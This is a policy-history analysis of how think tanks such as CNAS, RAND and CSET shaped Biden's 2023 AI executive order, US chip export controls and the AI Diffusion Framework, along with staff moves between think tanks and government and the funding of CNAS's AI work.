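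The number 10^26 is also less distinctive than it looks. It is the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted a round number that exempted existing models but covered the next generation could have chosen it independently.

The duty to report safety tests had even more supporters. It covered red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Matheny had called for red-teaming before release. In July, seven leading companies promised the White House that internal and external experts would test their models, and CNAS staff published comments on the promises that month (CNAS, 2023). The order required less than Fist and colleagues had wanted. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

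Vivek Chilukuri, who directed CNAS's technology program, praised the order's general principles but warned that technical thresholds could become outdated. In the same set of comments, Scharre replied that the order told the Commerce Department to update them. Updating the thresholds would not address a later objection from writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), who argued that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, neither of which a training threshold captures.

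### The gap in the cloud rule

Foreign developers can train large models on chips rented from American cloud companies, which had at least 70 percent of the market by Fist's estimate. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

Fist noticed that the interim definition let cloud customers avoid a report by renting a smaller cluster and training for longer. The cloud rule applied only if a model needed more than 10^26 operations *and* the customer trained it on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The domestic rules applied the thresholds separately, so developers had to report a model that crossed one and owners had to report a cluster that crossed the other.

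A customer could have stayed below the threshold with little delay by using a slightly smaller cluster. At the same 30 percent utilisation, a cluster 1 percent below the threshold would have taken about nine hours longer than the original 39 days to finish the training run, and one half the size of the threshold would have taken about 77 days in total. The definition also mentioned a single data centre, so a customer might have avoided it by splitting the work between two sites, though that was technically harder. The Commerce Department could have closed both gaps, because the order let it change the definition.

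Fist and colleagues had proposed identity checks for anyone, American or foreign, who used the most powerful computing resources, "far less than 1%" of cloud users. They described this as a less ambitious version of Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order had called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers in general. Biden's order cited Trump's and extended the checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

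The identity checks therefore go back to Trump's order. The reports on large training runs are new, and resemble what both CNAS and Matheny had advised. Fist's criticism is some evidence that he didn't write the clause, since he would probably have avoided a loophole he spotted within three days.

### Biological models and DNA orders

Neither of the two July papers proposed the order's lower threshold for biological models. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left specialised models out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted rules would suit such models better. Fist later approved of the threshold, and called specialised biological models "a pretty clear way" for someone to do great harm with AI in the near term.

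The order also covered companies that sell custom-made DNA. Biosecurity experts want these companies to screen purchases because a customer could request the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. OSTP had 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require funding recipients to buy DNA only from companies that followed it.

No CNAS proposal for such screening is known from before the order. Drexel, commenting for CNAS, called screening a longstanding priority of biosecurity experts, independent of recent progress in AI. He wrote that about four-fifths of the companies already did some screening, which left loopholes for anyone who sought out the companies that did none. He attributed the attention to biology partly to industry. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had told senators that AI might greatly speed up work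 on bioweapons within two or three years.

### What the order left out

The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. It did not include the licences or the new regulator that Fist and colleagues had recommended. Scharre pointed out that it also did not settle what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

Others also wanted licences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had supported them before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and Josh Wallin of CNAS discussed his testimony in comments that CNAS (2023) published the next day. Matheny had called for a licensing regime in April, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). The order's omission of licensing doesn't prove that the White House disliked the idea, because a president cannot create a new regulator with broad licensing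 powers by executive order. Fist and colleagues had addressed that recommendation to Congress for this reason.

The order did not stop developers from publishing model weights. Scharre favoured export controls that would keep companies from publishing the weights of the most advanced models. Removing the safeguards from a large model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could cost a few hundred dollars. He argued that publication also undermined the controls on chips, since Chinese laboratories could download an American model instead of training their own. He granted that open weights helped start-ups and academics, and that restricting them was "a contentious idea".

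Scharre wrote this after Biden had signed the order, so the drafters could not have rejected this advice. They did have the July response, in which Fist and colleagues favored controlled access over downloads. The order instead told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. The department began the consultation on 13 December at an event that the Center for Democracy & Technology hosted and recorded in *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024). The department's July 2024 report advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. CNAS authors' views on model weights also changed later.

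The findings for each provision are as follows.

| Provision | Earlier advice from CNAS authors | Who else advised it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | A compute threshold; 10^26 as an example in a joint paper | Matheny | *Shared proposal* |
| Reports on biological models above 10^23 | None known | Unclear | No CNAS proposal to compare |
| Reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Track data centres able to train frontier models | Matheny, with a lower threshold | *Shared proposal* |
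| Reports on red-team tests | Tests before release, with outside evaluators | Matheny; AI companies | *Shared proposal* |
| Reports and identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Checks on all very large users | Trump's 2021 order; Matheny on training runs | *Shared proposal* |
| DNA screening | None known | Biosecurity experts | No CNAS proposal to compare |
| Limits on releasing weights | Controlled access in place of downloads | Some co-authors of the joint paper | *Not adopted*; consultation only |
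| Licences and a new regulator | Both | FCW on Matheny; Altman on licences | *Not adopted* |

### RAND and the drafting of section 4

RAND has a stronger claim than CNAS to having influenced the reporting rules, because its staff also had access to the drafting. Matheny held senior technology posts in the White House until mid-2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked at OSTP and the National Security Council, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

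In December 2023 the news outlet Politico reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed the story's author, his colleague Brendan Bordelon. Bordelon did not find it unusual for former officials at a think tank to stay close to the government. He was more concerned about RAND's links to effective altruism, a movement that pays particular attention to extreme risks from AI. RAND said that its funders did not influence its recommendations.

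Citing Politico, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote in a September 2024 letter to RAND that Alstott and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had described its part more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

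Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to the Senate on 19 September 2023. The first concerned large computing clusters that could train powerful AI. The match is weaker evidence than Cruz supposed, because the president signed the order only six weeks later. Much of the text probably existed when Alstott testified, so he may have been recommending provisions he had already helped to draft. Matheny's April and June testimony is better evidence because it came earlier. Cruz also had a political purpose. He described the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, although the reporting rules in section 4.2 concern how companies build, test and protect models.

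If Politico's account is right, RAND staff helped write section 4. Nobody has reported anything similar about CNAS, and no official is known to have credited its researchers. CNAS may still have helped indirectly. It sent its response to the White House office where Alstott used to work, and officials may have found advice easier to accept when they read similar versions from several places.

These sources were not fully independent, however. Open Philanthropy, which paid for CNAS's AI safety project, also funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. Their researchers also worked together. In CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, four days before the order, Fist and Helen Toner of CSET discussed how to define frontier AI. That was too late to change much in the order, but the collaboration shows how ideas could pass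 between organisations before publication.

People from CSET also worked in the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The documents do not show which parts of the 2023 order he wrote.

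Senior officials had their own reasons to act. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, credits him with developing the administration's AI strategy. In spring 2023 Reed thought that people might not be worried enough about AI, and he invited three critics of the technology industry to the White House, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris. The administration would therefore probably have issued some order without any of the think tanks, though perhaps not with these thresholds.

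### The 2024 memorandum and the revocation

The Commerce Department started collecting reports from developers in early 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI*, the administration was preparing rules around that time that would make companies tell the government when they began to build powerful models. The department proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have made the developers' reports quarterly. The department had finalized neither rule when Biden left office.

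The order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum, which officials had 270 days to draft. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the main point of contact for companies that agreed to government testing. The National Security Agency would test models for dangerous cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would test them for nuclear risks. A companion document prohibited agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, a commitment that the revised Political Declaration had dropped.

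In July 2023, Fist and colleagues suggested that the National Security Agency could advise evaluators on cyber abilities, and they pointed to the Energy Department's experience with dangerous science. Both agencies were obvious choices given their existing work, and the 2023 order had already told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and biological threats, so the match is at most a *shared proposal*. Testing remained voluntary, so the memorandum brought the government no closer to the licences that CNAS researchers had wanted.

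Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, but the revocation did not cover the memorandum. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy.

Several products of the order outlasted it. The AI Safety Institute continued as CAISI. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace OSTP's 2024 framework for DNA screening, so some form of screening remained federal policy. California adopted the order's threshold for general models in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an AI safety act that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

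## Chip export rules under Biden

Biden's 2023 order required reports on powerful AI models but did not stop companies from building them. His administration's export controls went further by barring companies from selling some products to China. BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, issued the main rules in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025. CNAS authors had been calling for controls on chip-making machines since 2019, but they mostly wanted narrow controls on the chips themselves and wanted allies to take part. In 2022 the administration restricted sales of the best AI chips to all of China before its allies had agreed.

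### Machines before chips

Martijn Rasser, Scharre, Horowitz and three colleagues made the earliest of these proposals in CNAS's *The American AI Century* (December 2019). China imported most of its chips and wanted to make more itself, but it needed foreign machines to do so. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the world market for chip-making equipment, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print the most advanced chips. *The American AI Century* therefore proposed that the United States agree with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on broad limits on selling this equipment to China. It recommended that controls on chips themselves be "rare and targeted", like those on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

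In the same month, *Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019), a report that Congress had required, repeated the advice with one change, recommending that the United States restrict equipment sales itself and negotiate with allies "in parallel". Rasser and Scharre co-wrote both reports, so they had already accepted that Washington might move first. Several other co-authors, including Ely Ratner and Peter Harrell, joined the Biden administration in 2021.

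The government had sources other than CNAS for the idea of equipment controls. Trump's officials were already pressing the Dutch to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, describes "a continuity of action" between the two administrations in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* and names Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, as a source of the policy. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also recommended equipment controls.

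CNAS's later work focused more on allies. *Common Code* (2020), by Rasser and four co-authors, proposed a technology alliance of leading democracies whose members would align their controls on chip-making equipment. The alliance would decide by consensus, so the Netherlands or Japan could have blocked a common policy.

CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), which Rasser wrote two months later, is much more sceptical. He argued that the United States rarely had enough control over a technology to act alone. If it tried, foreign competitors would take the sales, foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and China would spend more on replacements. In 2002, government auditors had found American limits on chip-making equipment ineffective, largely because European and Japanese companies kept selling it. Rasser wanted controls only where the buyer had no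 other way to get the technology, and in most cases only if allies imposed them too.

*Rewire* (Miller 2022) came closest to the eventual rule. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, advised the government to deepen controls on equipment "including component parts, with allies". CNAS published his report on 19 September 2022, 18 days before BIS restricted those parts. The policy was well advanced by then, as the government's first limits on Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips had become public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. An Air Force office had paid for Miller's report, so part of the government was already interested in the subject.

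### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called the new rule the most expansive export control action in decades in CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*. It restricted four kinds of exports to China:

- the most powerful AI chips, and computers that contained them
- machines for factories that make advanced chips, which for processors meant the 14-nanometre generation or newer
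- parts that Chinese companies could use to build such machines themselves
- work by Americans who helped those factories, for example by adjusting a machine.

The rule also reached companies outside the United States through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers foreign goods made with American technology. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip because it uses American machines and software.

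Rasser hosted Estevez at CNAS 20 days later. CNAS's transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), is one of the fullest early accounts of the rule by an official responsible for it. Estevez described the rule as part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July. When Rasser asked why the government had not waited for the Dutch and the Japanese, Estevez said that the rule was ready and that acting first showed the United States had "skin in the game". He added that only American companies made the 11 or so types of machine on the new list. If so, the machines met Rasser's 2020 test for the time being, although Estevez conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, could develop competing ones.

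Emily Kilcrease, who directed CNAS's economics program, was doubtful about the foreign direct product rule. She called its new use "clever and expansive" and said that US rules applied abroad had caused friction with allies before. Estevez replied that some governments preferred the United States to be "the bad guy", since they could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

Estevez also told Rasser that he had phoned him before taking the job because Rasser had described BIS as the most important agency nobody had heard of. A CNAS author therefore had access to the future head of BIS before the rule. The call does not count as *acknowledgement*, because Estevez was crediting an article about the agency's importance and did not connect it with the controls. He did the opposite of what Rasser had advised on the timing of allied support.

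Rasser still supported the policy. In December he and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, discussed its timing in Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) and called it "imperative" to persuade allies to restrict equipment too. CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) made a similar case on human rights grounds. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced the equipment controls that CNAS authors wanted, though after the American ones.

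### The stronger claim of Georgetown's center

The published advice of CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, matches the 2022 rule no better than CNAS's does, although commentators often credit CSET with the rule. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, called AI chips "not yet a promising target". It argued that China would respond to chip controls by building its own factories, and would succeed if it could still buy chipmaking machines, so governments should restrict the machines first. The 2022 rule restricted both at once, which addressed part of that concern.

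In January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, by Saif Khan, advised the United States and its allies to reduce "overbroad or unilateral export controls". Khan had been arguing for joint controls on equipment since December 2019, the month of the two CNAS reports, so neither organisation can claim to have had the idea well before the other.

CSET's advantage was that two of its former staff held White House jobs that covered chip export controls while the government prepared the rule. Khan became a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff in April 2021, and Matheny was at the White House until mid-2022. No public evidence shows which clauses either man drafted, and the rule was harsher than what Khan had recommended as a researcher. He may have changed his mind, or other officials may have overruled him. Even so, working on chip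 policy inside the White House is better evidence of influence than Rasser's phone call. The two organisations were also connected, since Rasser's co-author Wolf was a fellow at CSET.

For CNAS, the equipment controls are a *shared proposal*. Its authors' preference for "rare and targeted" controls on chips was *not adopted*.

### Loopholes and the 2023 update

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both, because it performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (312 × 16 = 4,992) and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400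 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

BIS concluded that chips such as the A800 offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under control. It added a test of processing power relative to a chip's area, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by selling many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

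In June, CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), by Fist and two co-authors, warned that Chinese buyers were also smuggling chips through neighbouring countries and renting them through the cloud. The wider list of countries addressed part of the smuggling problem. BIS did not restrict cloud rental but asked for public comments on it, and both CNAS experts (CNAS, 2024) and CSET researchers responded. The update therefore only partly matches the June warning, and BIS had its own reasons to act, since Nvidia was selling the A800 openly.

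A second CNAS article that autumn took a different position. Published in Foreign Policy (2023) ten days before the update, it argued that broad chip controls could weaken American companies' hold on the market. Washington would then lose a way to govern dangerous AI later, since it can restrict chips only while the world depends on American technology. The update broadened the controls further.

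### A plan to count the chips

One week after the update, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller think tank. They guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. They said a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. They called these figures highly uncertain, and under some assumptions their simulations reached hundreds of thousands.

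Their main proposal was a registry of exported AI chips, with random inspections. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. Under the plan, owners would report every resale or loss. BIS would pick chips at random and give the owners a short deadline to mail them to an American government office. An owner who had secretly sent a chip to China would struggle to get it back in time.

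The plan needs few inspections because it is meant to detect only large-scale smuggling. Fist and Grunewald assumed one million exported chips and wanted a 90 percent chance of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing:

1. One chip in 100 is missing, so a random inspection has a 99 percent chance of picking one that is still in place.
2. The chance that *n* inspections all miss the smuggling is 0.99 to the power *n*.
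3. That chance falls to 10 percent when *n* = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 229.
4. Repeating the check every six months takes about 460 inspections a year.

The method is much less likely to detect smaller smuggling operations. If smugglers had taken 2,000 chips, the same 229 inspections would have had only a 37 percent chance of finding a missing one. Yet Fist and Grunewald wrote that a laboratory needs "thousands or even tens of thousands" of chips to develop a leading model, and they hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds a year. BIS could have raised the odds by inspecting more chips. They estimated that a system able to check 30,000 chips a year would cost $10–12 million, about 5 percent of the bureau's budget.

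They also proposed a licence for bulk orders, help for Asian governments to check buyers, and about $57 million more a year for BIS, including some $45 million for improvements that CSIS had recommended. BIS did not create the registry, their central proposal, under Biden. CNAS authors later turned to chips that could confirm their own location.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The earlier rules focused on China and countries that might pass chips to it. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered the whole world and divided countries into three groups.

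- *Close partners.* Companies based in 18 countries and territories, including Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips for use there with few restrictions.
- *Most other countries.* Each had a cap on its imports for 2025 to 2027. This group included India, the United Arab Emirates and even some NATO members, such as Poland.
- *Countries under an American arms embargo.* China, Russia and about 20 others remained almost entirely cut off.

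The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million units of processing performance, calculated the same way as the A100's 4,992. This equalled roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, which count for about 15,800 units each. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap.

Companies that passed a security review could go well beyond this limit. One from the middle group could buy about 320,000 chips over two years. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could build data centres in middle-group countries under a general approval, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of those countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent in the United States and partner countries, and American companies had to keep at least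 half in the United States.

The framework also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights. Scharre had wanted export controls to stop developers from doing so.

The table sets the proposals and the three rules in date order.

| Date | Proposal or rule | Relation between them |
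|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | CNAS, *The American AI Century*: broad equipment controls with allies, few chip controls | Came first; *shared proposal* on equipment, *not adopted* on chips |
| December 2019 | Ratner and colleagues: the same, with allied talks in parallel | Closest to the order of events in 2022; *shared proposal* |
| October 2020 | CNAS, *Common Code*: democracies align equipment controls | Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023; the alliance was *not adopted* |
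| December 2020 | CNAS, *Rethinking Export Controls*: act with allies in most cases | *Not adopted* in 2022 |
| 19 September 2022 | Miller: add component parts, with allies | Probably too late to affect the rule |
| **7 October 2022** | **Controls on AI chips, machines, parts and American workers** | |
| June 2023 | CNAS, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*: warning about smuggling and cloud rental | Update covered more countries but left cloud rental open |
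| **17 October 2023** | **New chip thresholds and more countries** | |
| 24 October 2023 | Fist and Grunewald: registry, inspections, bulk licences | Came after the update; registry *not adopted* |
| **January 2025** | **Diffusion Framework: country groups, caps, vetted buyers** | Vetting resembles the bulk licence; no known CNAS proposal for caps |

Of CNAS's proposals, the bulk licence comes closest to being a source for the framework. Fist and Grunewald had suggested that BIS could check a large buyer once and then allow it unlimited purchases. The framework treats vetted companies similarly, but with limits. However, BIS had run a programme for trusted foreign buyers since 2007 and extended it to data centres in autumn 2024, so the match is at most a *shared proposal*. A later report, CNAS (2025), described the caps on most of the world as "unprecedented".

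RAND's part in the framework is less clear than its part in the 2023 executive order. In May 2024 its researchers published a detailed study of how to protect model weights from theft, a risk the framework's security conditions also address. RAND's best-known analysis of the framework, by Lennart Heim, appeared only after the framework was announced. Heim had been one of Fist's co-authors on the June 2023 article, so the two think tanks drew on some of the same expertise. No official is known to have credited either think tank with the country groups or caps. CSET again had a former researcher close to the decision in Ben Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI.

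Estevez told The Wire China that he "wasn't a big fan" of some parts of the framework but thought the method was good, because approved companies could get all the chips they needed if they met standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and remote access. The remote access standard would have dealt with some of the cloud rental that Fist and his co-authors had warned about in 2023, but it never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

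## Staff moves, funders and conflict-of-interest criticism

Two former CSET researchers worked on chip policy inside the White House, which is the best evidence for CSET's influence on the chip rules. At least 16 CNAS alumni were in the Biden administration by February 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). However, few of them held jobs that covered AI or chips. CNAS's work depends on money from companies, foundations and government offices with a stake in AI policy, and critics argue that donors shape its researchers' advice.

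### Who moved into government

The day after Biden's inauguration, CNAS (2021) congratulated its people on their new posts. The announcement covered full-time staff, part-time adjuncts, people who had left earlier and two board members. The table separates these groups and adds later appointments.

| Person | Tie to CNAS | Government post | AI or chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under Biden** | | | |
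| Ely Ratner | Staff: executive vice president | Adviser to the defence secretary from January 2021; assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security, July 2021 to January 2025 | Partly, through China policy |
| Susanna Blume | Staff: head of the defence program | Head of the Pentagon's cost assessment office from January 2021 | Only through budgets |
| Elizabeth Rosenberg | Staff: head of the economics program | Treasury counselor from January 2021; later assistant secretary for terrorist financing | No |
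| Kayla Williams | Staff: head of the veterans program | Assistant secretary of veterans affairs from 2021 | No |
| Victoria Nuland | Former chief executive, 2018–2019 | Under secretary of state for political affairs, 2021–2024 | Partly, through general diplomacy |
| Colin Kahl | Former senior fellow | Under secretary of defense for policy, April 2021 to July 2023 | Yes, both |
| Derek Chollet | Former staff | State Department counselor from 2021 | No |
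| Kurt Campbell | Co-founder, board member | White House Indo-Pacific coordinator, 2021–2024; deputy secretary of state, 2024–2025 | Partly, through China policy |
| Avril Haines | Board member | Director of national intelligence, 2021–2025 | Partly, through spy agencies' use of AI |
| Peter Harrell | Adjunct | White House senior director for international economics, 2021–2022 | Yes, chips |
| David Cohen | Adjunct | Deputy director of the CIA, 2021–2025 | Partly, as for Haines |
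| Michael Horowitz | Adjunct | Pentagon policy official from April 2022 | Yes, military AI |
| **Under Trump** | | | |
| Elbridge Colby | Former head of the defence program, 2018–2019 | Under secretary of defense for policy since April 2025 | Yes, both |
| David Feith | Adjunct | White House senior director for technology and national security until April 2025 | Yes, both |

None of the three Biden officials whose jobs clearly covered AI or chips came straight from CNAS's full-time staff. Harrell and Horowitz were adjuncts, and Kahl had left years earlier. Scharre, Rasser and Fist, who wrote or co-wrote many of the proposals on AI and chips, did not join the administration.

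Harrell is the person most likely to have brought CNAS's ideas about chips into the White House. He co-wrote *Rising to the China Challenge*, the 2019 report that advised Washington to restrict chip-making equipment while it negotiated with allies, and his White House job covered economic competition with China. But no public record connects him with a particular clause of the October 2022 rule, and as a CNAS adjunct he had other professional ties.

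Not every announced appointment went ahead. On 8 January 2021 CNAS reported that Biden had picked Andrea Kendall-Taylor, head of its transatlantic program, as the White House's senior director for Russia. She was not on the list that CNAS published two weeks later, and she stayed at the think tank.

Some people also advise the government without leaving CNAS. Robert Work, a former CNAS chief executive and deputy defence secretary, was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence while holding a senior affiliation with the think tank. Like CNAS authors, the commission recommended controls on chip-making equipment and human control over nuclear launches. Because Work had a role in both organisations, the commission was not a fully independent source of that advice.

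### What a move can carry

A researcher who enters government brings arguments she has already worked out, and sometimes a published report to give her new colleagues. She also has former colleagues she can ask to explain a chip threshold, and they can call her to complain about it. If her new office is in charge of a policy, she may write the first draft, as Horowitz probably did for parts of the Political Declaration.

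Presidents tend to hire people who already agree with them, so none of this shows that the think tank gave her the ideas. Biden's advisers wanted a tougher policy on China and could have found someone with views like Ratner's without CNAS. A new official must also satisfy superiors, lawyers and other departments, which may be why the 2022 chip rule went further than Saif Khan's earlier advice.

It is hard to tell from a job title what its holder did. Campbell's posts gave him a part in almost every decision about China, but that makes him only a possible channel for CNAS's advice on chips. The evidence of a link would be stronger if a memo or an interview showed that he argued for a specific proposal by a CNAS author.

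### Kahl and Colby in the same post

Kahl under Biden and Colby under Trump both served as under secretary of defense for policy, so comparing their records is a rough test of whether CNAS alumni share a view of AI. The under secretary oversees the Pentagon's work on export controls, according to Colby's answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also makes the under secretary one of the three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons at each senior review.

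Kahl's organisation included Horowitz's office. During his time there, the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 and helped to launch the Political Declaration.

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The memorandum reversed several of Biden's oversight requirements and required Colby's department, the Pentagon, to revise the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline.

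Colby was a senior fellow at CNAS before the first Trump administration (ProPublica 2019). He then led the Pentagon's policy work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which shifted the Pentagon's focus to competition with other great powers, and returned to CNAS that June to run its defence program (CNAS 2018). He left that job in 2019, the year he helped to found the Marathon Initiative, another think tank (Marathon Initiative 2022).

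His public statements barely reflect CNAS's work on the dangers of AI. When senators asked about his qualifications, he mentioned his government service, his work on commissions and his book on China, but left out CNAS, possibly for political reasons, since two Democrats had founded the think tank. At his confirmation hearing he said that advances in drones and AI could make Trump's planned missile shield cheaper and easier to build, according to The Washington Times (2025). Many CNAS researchers would probably agree, but the remark is about the benefits of AI and does not address accidents or loss of control.

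Colby may never have held the views on catastrophic risk that CNAS's AI researchers later published. He worked mainly on a possible war with China over Taiwan, and he left three years before the AI safety project began. CNAS also has no official position on AI, so he can't be said to have abandoned one. His case shows that past employment at CNAS predicts very little about an official's AI policy, and the president's wishes seem to matter far more.

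The revision of the directive is a better test of CNAS's influence than Colby's biography, because the directive's central requirement, senior review, dates back to the version that Scharre's group drafted in 2012. Even if the requirement survives, crediting CNAS would still require evidence that Colby defended it and that he did so because of CNAS.

Colby's appointment has not protected CNAS's own relations with the Pentagon. In 2026 the department announced that it would limit its ties with the think tank, and Colby was still in office in October of that year (Harper, 2026, *Colby approves Pentagon policy for 'cyber operations-peculiar' monetary awards*).

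Feith's White House job was closer to AI policy than Colby's, but he had little time to affect that policy. The 21st Century China Center's *David Feith* describes him as senior director for technology and national security, and the Hudson Institute's *David Feith* lists his CNAS affiliation. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House dismissed him and several colleagues in April 2025, after the far-right activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office. He was gone before the administration dropped Biden's diffusion framework in May and published its AI Action Plan in July.

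### Moves into CNAS and to other think tanks

People also bring ideas from government to CNAS. Vivek Chilukuri worked on technology policy for the Democratic senator Michael Bennet before taking over CNAS's technology program. Emily Kilcrease came from the Office of the US Trade Representative, and Daniel Remler from the State Department.

Kahl returned to CNAS as an author in February 2025, when he and three CNAS researchers published *Averting AI Armageddon*, a report on nuclear weapons and AI in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. He had by then run the Pentagon's policy office for two years, so the report drew on official experience as well as CNAS research.

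Other researchers moved to different think tanks. Tim Fist joined the Institute for Progress, which promotes faster innovation, but kept an adjunct post at CNAS and continued to write about chip tracking. Gregory Allen, one of the CNAS experts who commented on Trump's 2019 order, went to the Pentagon's AI center and then to CSIS. Ratner joined the Marathon Initiative, which Colby had co-founded. These moves make it harder to credit a proposal to one institution, because an author may develop it at one think tank and promote it from another.

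### Who pays for the AI work

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest known funder of CNAS's AI research. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A smaller funder with similar concerns is Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. It described its support in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. These are the published amounts:

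| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Outreach on technological risk led by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary (September 2018) | $400,352 |
| Open Philanthropy | International working group on confidence-building measures for military AI | $101,187 over 18 months |
| Open Philanthropy | AI and security projects (October 2020) | $116,744 |
| Open Philanthropy | Planning for AI governance projects | $24,350 |
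| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | AI policy and governance (July 2022) | $5,149,398 over three years |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice | Further work on AI policy and governance | $8,324,325 over three years |
| Founders Pledge | Study of an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems (2023) | $100,000 |
| Effektiv Spenden, a German charity, on Founders Pledge's advice | Workshop to test the same ideas (2023) | $100,000 |

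The six grants linked to Open Philanthropy total about $14.1 million, and the two largest make up 95 percent of that. If spread evenly over three years, the largest grant comes to about $2.8 million a year, or about a fifth of the 2024 revenue that InfluenceWatch reports for CNAS. CNAS could do much less work on AI without this funder.

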